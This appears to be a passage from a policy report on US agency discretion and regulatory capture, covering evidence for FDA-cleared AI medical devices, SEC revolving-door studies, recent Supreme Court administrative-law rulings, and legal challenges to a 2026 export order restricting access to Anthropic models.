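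The public records are also a poor way to pass on what reviewers learned. To test a diagnostic program, a company needs to know the right answer for each image, perhaps from a biopsy or a panel of experts. For 56 of the 98 programs, the FDA's public summary omitted how the company had established the right answers. None described the instructions given to the people who labelled the training images. So the next company can see that the FDA accepted a product, but often can't see which evidence persuaded it. The FDA's reviewers have the confidential file and may know much more, so the precedent is more useful to them than to outsiders.

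### Does thin evidence lead to recalls?

If the FDA clears some AI devices on too little evidence, those devices might fail more often. Several studies have looked at the evidence, the failures or both. Windecker, Baj and colleagues counted the clinical studies in the FDA's public documents (*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 2025). Lee, Kramer and colleagues compared recalls of devices with and without reported validation (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Ren, Zheng and colleagues used the same devices as Windecker to estimate what affects the time until a recall (*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues searched for registered trials (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually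 tested on patient outcomes*, 2026).

| Study | Sample | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 AI devices on the FDA's list by August 2024 | Clinical performance studies in public documents | 56% reported a study, 24% reported that there was none, and 20% didn't say |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 AI devices, with recalls up to November 2024 | Recalls, by whether the FDA's summary reported validation | Recalls of 60 devices, with odds 2.8 times as high if there was no validation |
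| Ren and colleagues | The same 903 devices | Time from authorisation to recall | Recalls of 2.6% of devices with a clinical study and 7.8% of those without |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 AI devices authorised by December 5, 2025 | Registered trials linked to each device | 34 devices with a trial, of which three tested patient outcomes |

Windecker and colleagues counted 505 devices with a clinical study, while Abulibdeh counted only three that had been tested on patient outcomes. Both counts can be right because clinical performance studies usually measure accuracy, not outcomes such as death, stroke or a return to hospital. Of the 505 studies, at least 193 used existing data and only 12 were randomised, while the documents for 259 didn't include the design. A program can find bleeding in the brain very accurately and still not help patients if doctors would have found the bleeding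 just as soon without it.

The recall studies suggest that untested devices do worse, but the evidence is weaker than the threefold difference in the table makes it look. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between devices, the estimated risk of recall was 39% higher for devices whose documents didn't say whether there had been a clinical study, with a plausible range from 16% lower to 3.5 times as high. They counted this as a sign of increased risk because they used a fairly lenient threshold, an 80% probability that the risk was higher.

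Hardware seems to matter more. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. Some of these recalls may have been for electrical or mechanical faults, which would not show whether the FDA examined the AI properly.

Recalls also depend on whether anyone notices a fault. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. But large companies tend to have more customers to discover a fault and more staff to report it. A small company's program could be making the same mistake in a few hospitals where nobody is checking. Companies can also fix a fault through an ordinary software update, which the study counts only if they labelled it a recall.

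Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events for AI products, 43% of them within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Early recalls suggest problems that better testing before sale might have caught, although closer monitoring of new AI products could produce the same pattern.

Thin public summaries also don't prove that the FDA's review was thin, because companies may give the agency studies that they never publish. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept this point. They found trials mostly through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed a trial that the summary didn't link to. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the record may be no worse for AI than for other devices.

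None of these studies directly tests whether the FDA treats like cases alike. Some devices had clinical studies and others didn't, but that doesn't show that the FDA was inconsistent, because a program that measures the size of an organ may need less evidence than one that diagnoses cancer. A better test would compare what the FDA required for pairs of programs that do the same job and that it reviewed at about the same time. Researchers would need the confidential files to do this well, so the FDA would have to give them access or make the comparison itself.

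## Does informal oversight favour the firms it oversees?

An agency can treat similar firms alike and still be too lenient with all of them. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and tend to get regulation "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit" (quoted in Carpenter and Moss, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, 2014). A limit on new competitors may be worth millions to each existing firm but cost each customer only a few dollars. The firms therefore organise and offer politicians money and votes, while few customers find it worthwhile to organise. One of Stigler's examples was American states' weight limits on trucks, which helped the railways.

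Stigler also thought researchers could work out a policy's real purpose from who gained by it. This makes capture too easy to find, because almost any regulation helps somebody. A rule that requires seat belts helps the companies that make them, but it may still exist to save lives.

Carpenter and Moss propose a stricter test. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that other people could challenge and prove wrong.
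2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended this, and did enough to have plausibly caused much of the change.

Carpenter and Moss also think capture is usually a matter of degree. Under weak capture, an industry's influence makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or started again. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. An industry may also want less regulation, and they call this kind of capture corrosive. Informal practice makes it easier, since an agency can stop enforcing a requirement without repealing it.

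The FDA's clearance of Menaflex, a knee implant, comes close to meeting all three conditions. The agency reversed itself despite a failed trial, after members of Congress had pressed the maker's case. But Carpenter and Moss define capture as something consistent or repeated, so one bad decision doesn't show that device makers had captured the FDA. The agency's January 2026 changes to its software guidance are much weaker evidence of capture. Many companies welcomed them, but officials may simply have thought the old version was too strict.

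The test is hardest to apply under an open-ended standard. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers can look to statutes for the public interest and ask whether a policy serves the industry instead of what Congress intended. But NHTSA's statute refers only to "unreasonable risk". If the agency tolerated a fairly high crash rate among automated cars, the statute wouldn't show whether that was capture or judgment.

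### Information and shared outlook

Firms can influence officials without offering them anything. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which firms gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). For example, officials who receive 5,000 pages of test results may have time to check only the company's summary.

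An agency can also depend on a company that gives it very little information. Suppose a company makes an app that recommends blood thinner doses, tries it in ten hospitals, and finds that it works badly in two. The company might argue, perhaps sincerely, that those two hospitals had unusual patients, and propose a standard test that leaves such patients out. The FDA has no data of its own on the app, so it might well agree. Later companies would then use the same test.

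James Kwak, another legal scholar, described "cultural capture", in which officials come to see problems as the industry does. They may think of people in the industry as members of their own group, know them personally, or admire their expertise and success. For example, the SEC's enforcement lawyers often deal with lawyers who defend companies, but rarely with those who sue on behalf of shareholders. An article in ProMarket suggests the enforcement lawyers may pick up the defence lawyers' low opinion of shareholder lawsuits.

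Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a shared outlook counts as capture only if firms deliberately created it and it harms the public. The test is sensible for researchers who want to assign blame, but an agency should worry about hearing only one side even if nobody planned it.

### Is rulemaking any less exposed?

Informal practice seems to make both kinds of influence easier. When the FDA meets a company to discuss a new app, rival companies, doctors and patients usually don't know about the meeting. They can't object if the proposed test is weak, so the FDA doesn't have to answer their objections. The first company in a new category also helps set the terms for those that follow. That company is less likely to be small, since Stern found that firms short of cash tend to avoid going first, and the nine companies in the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot included Apple and Samsung.

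But industry also has a great deal of influence over rulemaking, some of it private. Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* deals with off-the-record conversations before an agency proposes a rule, when lobbyists can try to shape the proposal or stop it. Later, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the most important rules and meets people who want to change them. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that 65% of the participants in these meetings represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups. Rules discussed in these meetings were 29% more likely to change, though lobbyists may ask for meetings mostly when they think a change is likely. In *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), Haeder and Yackee argue that lobbying at this stage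 can work, especially when interest groups agree.

Agencies issue most guidance without this review. Mercatus Center's *Where Is the OIRA Oversight of FDA Guidance Documents?* counts 444 final FDA guidance documents after January 2007, when President George W. Bush extended the review to important guidance. The White House office listed only one FDA notice as reviewed over the same period. An agency that chooses guidance therefore gives lobbyists one less place to make their case, but it also avoids a check from outside the agency.

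Tran and colleagues summarise research in which businesses had more influence over final rules than other commenters in the public part of rulemaking, too. They also describe a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency has to consider comments, but it can reject them all. The main advantage of rulemaking is the public record, which lets a court or a journalist see what objections the agency received and how it answered them.

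### The study of 41 FDA policies

The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee compared the two procedures directly. She chose 41 policies that the FDA finished between 2009 and 2014, 20 of which began as proposed rules and 21 as draft guidance. Two graduate students compared the drafts, the comments and the final texts to see whether organisations got what they had asked for. A survey firm also telephoned the organisations, and 227 of them (38%) responded.

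*Hidden Politics?* (Yackee, 2020) reports that organisations were more successful with guidance than with rules, both by the students' measure and in the organisations' own opinion. *Guidance on Regulatory Guidance* (Yackee, 2021) reports that the FDA was almost 30% more likely to move at least partly towards one of an organisation's main requests when writing guidance than when writing rules. This estimate accounts for each policy's complexity and prominence, the number of comments it received, and the kind of organisation making the request.

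The survey, which Haeder and Yackee (2020) also use in *Policies that Bind?*, provides similar evidence. When asked which they had a better chance of influencing, 51% of the organisations chose guidance and 35% chose rules. Large organisations and those based in Washington were no more likely than others to choose guidance, but drug companies were. Even so, 42% said that the FDA often or nearly always used guidance when it should have made a rule.

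This is good evidence that the FDA is more flexible when it writes guidance, but it doesn't prove capture. Some of the requested changes may have corrected mistakes, and the study didn't measure whether the changes helped or hurt patients. The FDA also chose which procedure to use, and it may prefer guidance for subjects where it is already willing to compromise.

The FDA asked for public comments on all 41 policies. A statute requires this for important guidance, and Yackee says no other federal agency has such a duty. The study therefore compares two fairly open procedures. It provides no direct evidence about private letters, settlements or meetings with a single applicant, where firms may have even more influence.

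### SEC lawyers who leave for private practice

Many people suspect that officials go easy on firms that might later hire them. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) tested this on 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. If they had been trying to please future employers, their cases should have ended more leniently. But law firms might prefer to hire lawyers who had proved their skill by winning tough cases, which would give ambitious lawyers a reason to be aggressive.

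The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Cases involving SEC lawyers who later went to private firms ended in higher damages, but did not differ on the other two measures.

The difference was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for such work, rather than a middling one, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. Lawyers would have the most reason to curry favour with these firms, so the result fits poorly with the capture account.

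A few results fit that account better. Some outcomes were weaker when lawyers who later joined these specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. The tougher lawyers may also have been more able. The study tried to adjust for ability using law school and experience, but these are rough measures.

The larger problem is that the study looks only at what happens after the SEC has filed a civil case. An official who wanted to do a firm a favour could more safely drop the investigation, and the SEC doesn't publish data on people it investigated but never charged. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, made this point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, where he said his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before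 litigation. POGO's report *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) describes former staff routinely helping companies win exemptions and soften penalties. The report and the study could both be right, because an SEC lawyer who fights hard in court may later use what he or she learned to get a client an exemption.

*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive. This seems fair for the agency as a whole, but the study leaves out exemptions and no-action letters, where SEC officials have particularly wide discretion.

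### What do experts say about AI policy?

In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most didn't think that the industry had captured US policy, but many were worried about how much influence it had. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. Only three interviews dealt with companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. The experts mentioned these kinds of influence most often:

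| Kind of influence | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research and researchers that officials rely on | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or release only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
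| Media capture | Influence press coverage, for example through sponsored articles | 7 |

These numbers measure what the experts worried about, not how well each method works. The interviewer also gave them a list of methods, which may have prompted some of the answers. Still, nine experts mentioned companies managing what officials could learn, while only one mentioned companies flooding officials with information. For AI, secrecy may be a bigger problem than the excess information Wagner describes.

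Later work on public comments partly supports this. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but in comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Businesses therefore don't seem to be overwhelming agencies with published evidence. Information capture is still possible, because a company can describe its own tests without citing anything, or save its most persuasive data for a private meeting.

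Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more pessimistic. They found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, and want the public to treat the problem as an emergency. However, some of the conduct they count, such as violating privacy or copyright law, wouldn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test unless it also changed policy. Their numbers also depend on what journalists chose to report, and they say the study doesn't measure how much capture occurs.

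*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including teachers, lawyers and the healthcare industry, and that they, like AI companies, could try to sway a regulator. Radiologists, for example, might press the FDA to be stricter with a diagnostic program than its risks justify.

### Can officials use discretion to reward and punish?

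Officials, or the politicians above them, can also put pressure on firms, the reverse of what happens in capture. In September 1972, President Richard Nixon, angry about the Washington Post's reporting on Watergate, told aides in a taped conversation that the paper would have "damnable" problems when its television stations had to renew their FCC licences. Some of Nixon's supporters soon challenged the licences of the company's two stations in Florida. The company kept the licences but spent more than $1 million defending them.

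Officials can more easily punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety when nobody has written down what a firm must show. They can delay the company's exemption, ask it for another study, or stop exercising enforcement discretion in its favour, and each decision may look like ordinary caution. The company may not complain, since it will need the same officials again. Other companies that see what happened may also try to please the government in ways that have nothing to do with safety.

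Favouritism of this kind may harm most of an industry while helping a few firms, so the usual tests for capture could miss it. A better test would compare firms with similar products or similar violations but different political connections. Birhane and colleagues mention Elon Musk's $250 million in donations to groups supporting Donald Trump and the Trump administration's decision to halt or drop hundreds of cases of alleged corporate wrongdoing. But that doesn't show that donors' firms did better than other firms. New officials often drop cases because they have different priorities or think the cases are weak.

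How an agency chooses its leaders may make some difference. By law, no more than three of the SEC's five commissioners may belong to the same party, while the FDA and NHTSA each have a single head nominated by the president. But *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators* points out that this requirement doesn't apply to the SEC's staff, who make most of the everyday decisions.

### Which safeguards work?

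The simplest safeguard is to publish decisions and the reasons for them. This helps against both capture and favouritism, because competitors can ask why they got a different answer, but it is harder to get agencies to do it. In October 2019 an executive order required agencies to put all their current guidance in searchable online databases. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021. When Yackee checked the following month, every cabinet department had a web page for its guidance, but some had no searchable database, and the Treasury's page had only a notice that links would follow.

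Even an agency with good rules may bypass them. The International Bar Association's *FDA's Departure from conventional policymaking procedures* criticises the FDA for announcing new policies in journal articles that not everyone can read and that give readers no formal way to comment. None of this research measures whether publishing reasons reduces industry influence. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency would be enough.

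Agencies could also hear from more outsiders. Evidence from AI comments suggests that universities and civil society groups would bring research that companies don't cite. But inviting comments may not be enough, because organisations did especially well with FDA guidance even though anyone could comment on it. Public campaigns also have limits. *Policy Influence* finds that coalitions do better when they recruit more members of Congress, who tend to side with business-led coalitions.

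Expert committees can bring in outsiders earlier, while an agency is still deciding what evidence to ask for. But they need some protection from the agency itself, as the FDA's changes to the Menaflex committee showed.

Cooling-off periods restrict what officials can do after they leave. For a year after he left the SEC, Robert Khuzami, its former head of enforcement, could not appear before the agency on behalf of his new law firm's clients. But he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out. A longer or wider ban would close this gap, but deHaan and colleagues warn that the SEC might then have to pay more or accept weaker lawyers. If job prospects make some lawyers tougher, a ban would also remove that incentive. Their study didn't test cooling-off periods. A narrower rule that stopped officials from joining a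 company whose application they had just handled would probably do less harm to recruitment.

Expiry dates make an agency reconsider a favour that it might otherwise leave in place for decades. The FDA's draft software policy might have benefited from one. The SEC's second pilot of trading limits had an expiry date, which the agency extended repeatedly before making the limits permanent. Many American states tried something similar in the late 1970s, passing laws that would close agencies unless the legislature renewed them. Legislatures renewed most of the agencies, and several states later gave up the reviews. An expiry date also gives companies a reason to lobby again whenever it approaches. Expiry dates are likely to work better if the agency must publish what it has learned before renewing the arrangement, so that critics can examine it.

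## When do courts stop an agency from acting without criteria?

Under *Chenery*, an agency can still announce a new standard during a case. But since 2012 the Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to punish firms under standards the firms couldn't have known about, and to extend old statutes to new products.

### Fair notice

In 2001 the FCC published guidance on indecent broadcasting that treated brief references more leniently than repeated ones. Over the next two years, celebrities swore during two live awards shows on Fox, and ABC showed an actress's bare buttocks for about seven seconds in a police drama. In 2004 the FCC decided that even a single expletive could be indecent, and it later applied this stricter policy to the earlier Fox and ABC broadcasts. It found that Fox had broken the rules but didn't fine it, and it fined ABC stations about $1.24 million.

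In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (Kennedy, 2012), the Supreme Court set aside both findings by eight votes to none because the FCC "failed to give Fox and ABC fair notice" (SCOTUSblog's summary). The Court did not decide whether the new policy was lawful, so the FCC could still apply it to later broadcasts.

The managers in *Chenery* also learned the standard too late, and they lost. But the SEC had never told them that buying the shares was acceptable, and it took away only their profit. The FCC had published guidance that suggested the broadcasts were acceptable, and it was imposing penalties. Fair notice therefore helps most when a firm relied on something the agency had said. It didn't help the spoofer Michael Coscia, because Congress had defined spoofing before he did it.

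A firm that relied on an agency's silence also has some protection. For decades, drug companies paid no overtime to the sales representatives who visit doctors, because they regarded them as "outside salesmen", and the Department of Labor never objected. In 2009 the department began telling courts that the companies were wrong. At the time, courts usually deferred to an agency's reading of its own regulations. But in *Christopher v. SmithKline* (2012), decided five to four, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to defer because the companies would have faced "potentially massive liability" for what they did long before the department announced its view.

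The drug companies won only because the Court then interpreted the regulations itself and agreed with the companies. If the department's reading had been the best one, the companies could have owed the overtime even though that reading had surprised them.

### Deference to agencies

In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a Vietnam veteran sought backdated disability benefits, and his claim depended on the meaning of "relevant" in a regulation. The Court still allowed judges to defer to an agency's reading of its own regulations, but only under strict conditions. The regulation must still be ambiguous after a judge has tried every ordinary way of interpreting it. The agency's reading must be reasonable, draw on its expertise, and be its official and considered position. An SEC no-action letter would probably not qualify for deference, since it gives only one division's view.

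The Court went further with statutes in *Loper Bright* (2024). A federal agency had required some herring boats to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, at up to about $710 a day. The statute didn't clearly say whether the agency could require this. Since 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron*, so judges now have to find the best reading themselves. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if it is old and consistent.

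*Loper Bright* probably matters less for open-ended standards than it first appears. The Court accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", and judges then check mainly that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. So NHTSA should still have considerable freedom to decide how much risk from an automated car is "unreasonable". The FDA has less freedom to decide whether a program is a "device".

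Two decisions in 2025 also mostly favored agencies. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court upheld a statute that requires the FCC to raise "sufficient" money for telephone subsidies, so Congress can still set a goal without a number. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*, e-cigarette makers complained that FDA guidance had suggested they might not need long-term studies, and that the agency then rejected their applications for lack of strong evidence. The Court unanimously found the rejections consistent enough with the guidance. It sent back a narrower complaint about the FDA's failure to read marketing plans it had called important.

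These results give agencies a rather bad incentive to promise less in their guidance. The FCC's guidance was clear enough for broadcasters to rely on, so the agency couldn't punish them after changing its mind. The FDA had promised less, so it had more room to develop its test through individual decisions.

### Jury trials and major questions

The SEC accused a hedge fund manager of fraud before one of its own judges and imposed a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that defendants have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud. The SEC can still sue in federal court, but a contested case there takes more work, and a judge outside the agency decides what the law means. The ruling doesn't directly affect settlements, because a firm that settles gives up its trial. But firms may get better terms now that the SEC can't threaten to seek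 fraud penalties before its own judge.

*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) limits how much an agency can do with an old statute. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a duty to base power plant limits on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 it used that duty to push the country from coal towards gas and renewable power, instead of just requiring cleaner coal plants. The Court ruled that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of such economic and political importance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. The Court gave no threshold for "major", but it counted against the EPA that the agency had found a new power in a rarely used provision, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to create a similar programme.

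In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a 1977 emergency powers law didn't let President Trump impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. The government had argued that the doctrine shouldn't apply to foreign affairs, so the case matters for any attempt to control AI through trade law.

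The doctrine also makes waiting riskier for an agency. A rule that affects five small companies is unlikely to raise a major question, but the same rule might raise one 20 years later, when the industry employs a million people. This legal entrenchment adds to the political entrenchment that Wansley describes.

### The laboratory tests

The FDA waited decades before trying to regulate laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself. When Congress gave it power over medical devices in 1976, laboratories mostly made these tests by hand in small numbers, and the FDA used enforcement discretion to leave them alone. Later, many were complicated genetic tests that large companies sold across the country.

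Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, traces the FDA's repeated hesitation over laboratory-developed tests. The agency suggested in a 1992 draft that it had authority over the tests, but dropped the draft after laboratories objected. In 2014 it issued guidance proposing to phase in regulation over nine years. In 2016 a House committee told it to stop and work with Congress on a new law, but Congress never passed one. In 2020 lawyers at the FDA's parent department questioned whether the agency had the authority to regulate the tests.

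The FDA finally issued a legislative rule in May 2024. It worried that inaccurate tests could cause doctors to miss diagnoses or choose the wrong treatment. It estimated that the rule would initially affect about 79,000 tests at 1,181 laboratories and cost between $12.6 billion and $79 billion over two decades.

In March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, of a federal district court in Texas, cancelled the rule. He reasoned that "device" means a physical product, while a laboratory test is a service that uses physical products. A radiologist who reads an X-ray, for example, uses a device to provide a service. Jordan also thought that a separate law on laboratories, which Congress passed in 1988, would have been largely pointless if the FDA already had power over their tests.

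The FDA replied that the 1988 law deals with how well laboratories carry out tests, and the device law with how well the tests are designed. The distinction is sensible, and a judge applying *Chevron* might have accepted it if he had found the statute ambiguous. *LDTs Are Not Devices Under the FDCA* (Arnold & Porter, 2025) places the decision among the first challenges to FDA rules decided after *Loper Bright*. But Jordan thought the text was plain, so he might well have ruled the same way under *Chevron*. He didn't need to decide whether the rule raised a major question.

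The FDA's long restraint counted against it. Jordan found it implausible that tens of thousands of professionals had been openly breaking the law for decades, protected only by the agency's discretion, as the FDA's reading implied. The FDA said it had claimed the authority since 1977 but had rarely used it, so laboratories had little reason to challenge the claim in court.

The government didn't appeal, and the FDA formally rescinded the rule in September 2025. The agency had spent more than 30 years announcing, postponing and revising its plans before it could bind laboratories.

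The FDA's long practice of reviewing medical software is safer from legal challenge, because Congress has built on it. In 2016 Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device, which makes sense only if other software can be a device. That should protect the FDA even if another judge insists that a device be a physical product. By contrast, the FDA mostly did not regulate laboratory tests, and Congress considered changing that several times but didn't.

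### Rules or informal pressure?

These rulings give agencies some reasons to write rules. A published rule helps an agency answer a complaint about fair notice. Guidance has lost some of its advantage because judges are less likely to defer to its reading of the law. An agency that has to prove its case to a jury would also rather point to a specific requirement than to a general duty to act reasonably.

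However, a rule is easier to challenge in court than a meeting or a private request, which leaves much less for a court to review. The first laboratories sued 23 days after the FDA published its rule, and Jordan cancelled it nationwide before the first deadline. A June 2026 executive order asked AI companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory review that no statute authorized, but that a voluntary scheme lets the government and the largest companies make lasting rules outside the usual procedures.

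Critics with very different politics dislike the result. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and thinks it is worse than formal licensing because a company can hardly dispute an informal decision. The liberal Center for American Progress objects that the president took control of model releases "in near-total secrecy" and without explicit authority from Congress.

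Courts can sometimes stop informal pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views on guns. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. But an appeals court later gave the regulator immunity from damages, and most pressure on firms has nothing to do with opinions.

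Informal pressure seems more likely to increase at the FDA, where firms need approval, than at the SEC and NHTSA, which must be ready to win a contested case and would benefit more from a clear rule. Counting rules won't soon show whether agencies are moving more toward informal pressure or toward rules, because the Trump administration has been cutting regulation for other reasons.

### Could a court overturn an order blocking an AI model?

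In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew them for everyone until the department relented. Legion LegalTech, an American customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the order cancelled, claiming it had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm. The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

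A company that challenged a similar order could try several arguments:

| Argument | What the company would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | Using a model remotely isn't an "export" | Export decisions are exempt from ordinary judicial review |
| Major question | The government is using trade law to create a licensing system | One letter about two models may seem too small |
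| Fair notice | The government is punishing earlier conduct | An order that applies only from now on punishes nothing |
| Jury trial | The government wants a fine, as in a fraud case | An order to stop access isn't a fine |
| Free speech | The order restricts expression | Courts haven't settled whether a model is speech |
| Retaliation | Officials acted because the company criticised them | The company needs evidence of their motives |

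The argument about authority looks fairly strong on the merits. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence. It has often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet covered foreign nationals from every country.

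Under the export regulations, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it. A person who uses Fable gets answers to questions but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release. If it now read "release" more broadly, a judge applying *Kisor* might well refuse to defer to that reading.

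The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review counters that the regulations don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and finds its authority plausible. Controls on model weights fit the law best, but ordinary users never receive the weights. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. Remote access in general is harder to cover, and the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to it. A judge might infer from the bill that existing law doesn't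 cover remote access, although legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

A company with a good argument about the statute could still struggle to get a court to hear it, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on judicial review. The company would have to rely on the Constitution or show that the department had acted entirely beyond its powers. The Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to "a Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), because it so rarely succeeds.

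A permanent licensing system would be easier to challenge under the major questions doctrine than a single letter. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would need to pass a new law before an agency could license models. Thorlin (2026) thinks, in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, that the Court's rulings leave the government little room to regulate open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

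### Is an AI model speech?

The closest precedent also involved an export licence. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court held that source code is speech, and an appeals court panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules, so the case produced no binding decision.

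Model weights are less like speech than source code is, because people can't read them. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also argues that a law can restrict weights because of the dangerous things they make possible, without restricting any message.

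Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, focuses instead on what models write. Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and a company makes expressive choices when it selects training data and decides what its model should refuse to answer. The right to receive information seems the more promising argument against blocking a whole model. If the government blocked a model for fear that it would help hackers, it would also stop people from using it to write essays or learn history, so it would have to explain why better filters weren't enough.

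Even if models are speech, the government may be able to license them under the right procedure. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow this, but would be much more suspicious of an attempt to classify AI research as secret. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing of weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and persuade a judge that the film wasn't protected speech. Similar rules for AI would give a company a hearing and set a deadline for the government's decision, which an informal review may not offer.

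In August 2026 Anthropic won a free-speech case against the government, though not over the June order. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally when it labelled the company a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She found that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. The government was expected to fight the ruling, and a narrower case was still pending in another court. Officials' public attacks on Anthropic made their motives easier to prove. A company that received only a private letter citing national security would have much less evidence of motive.

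## How are governments overseeing frontier AI now?

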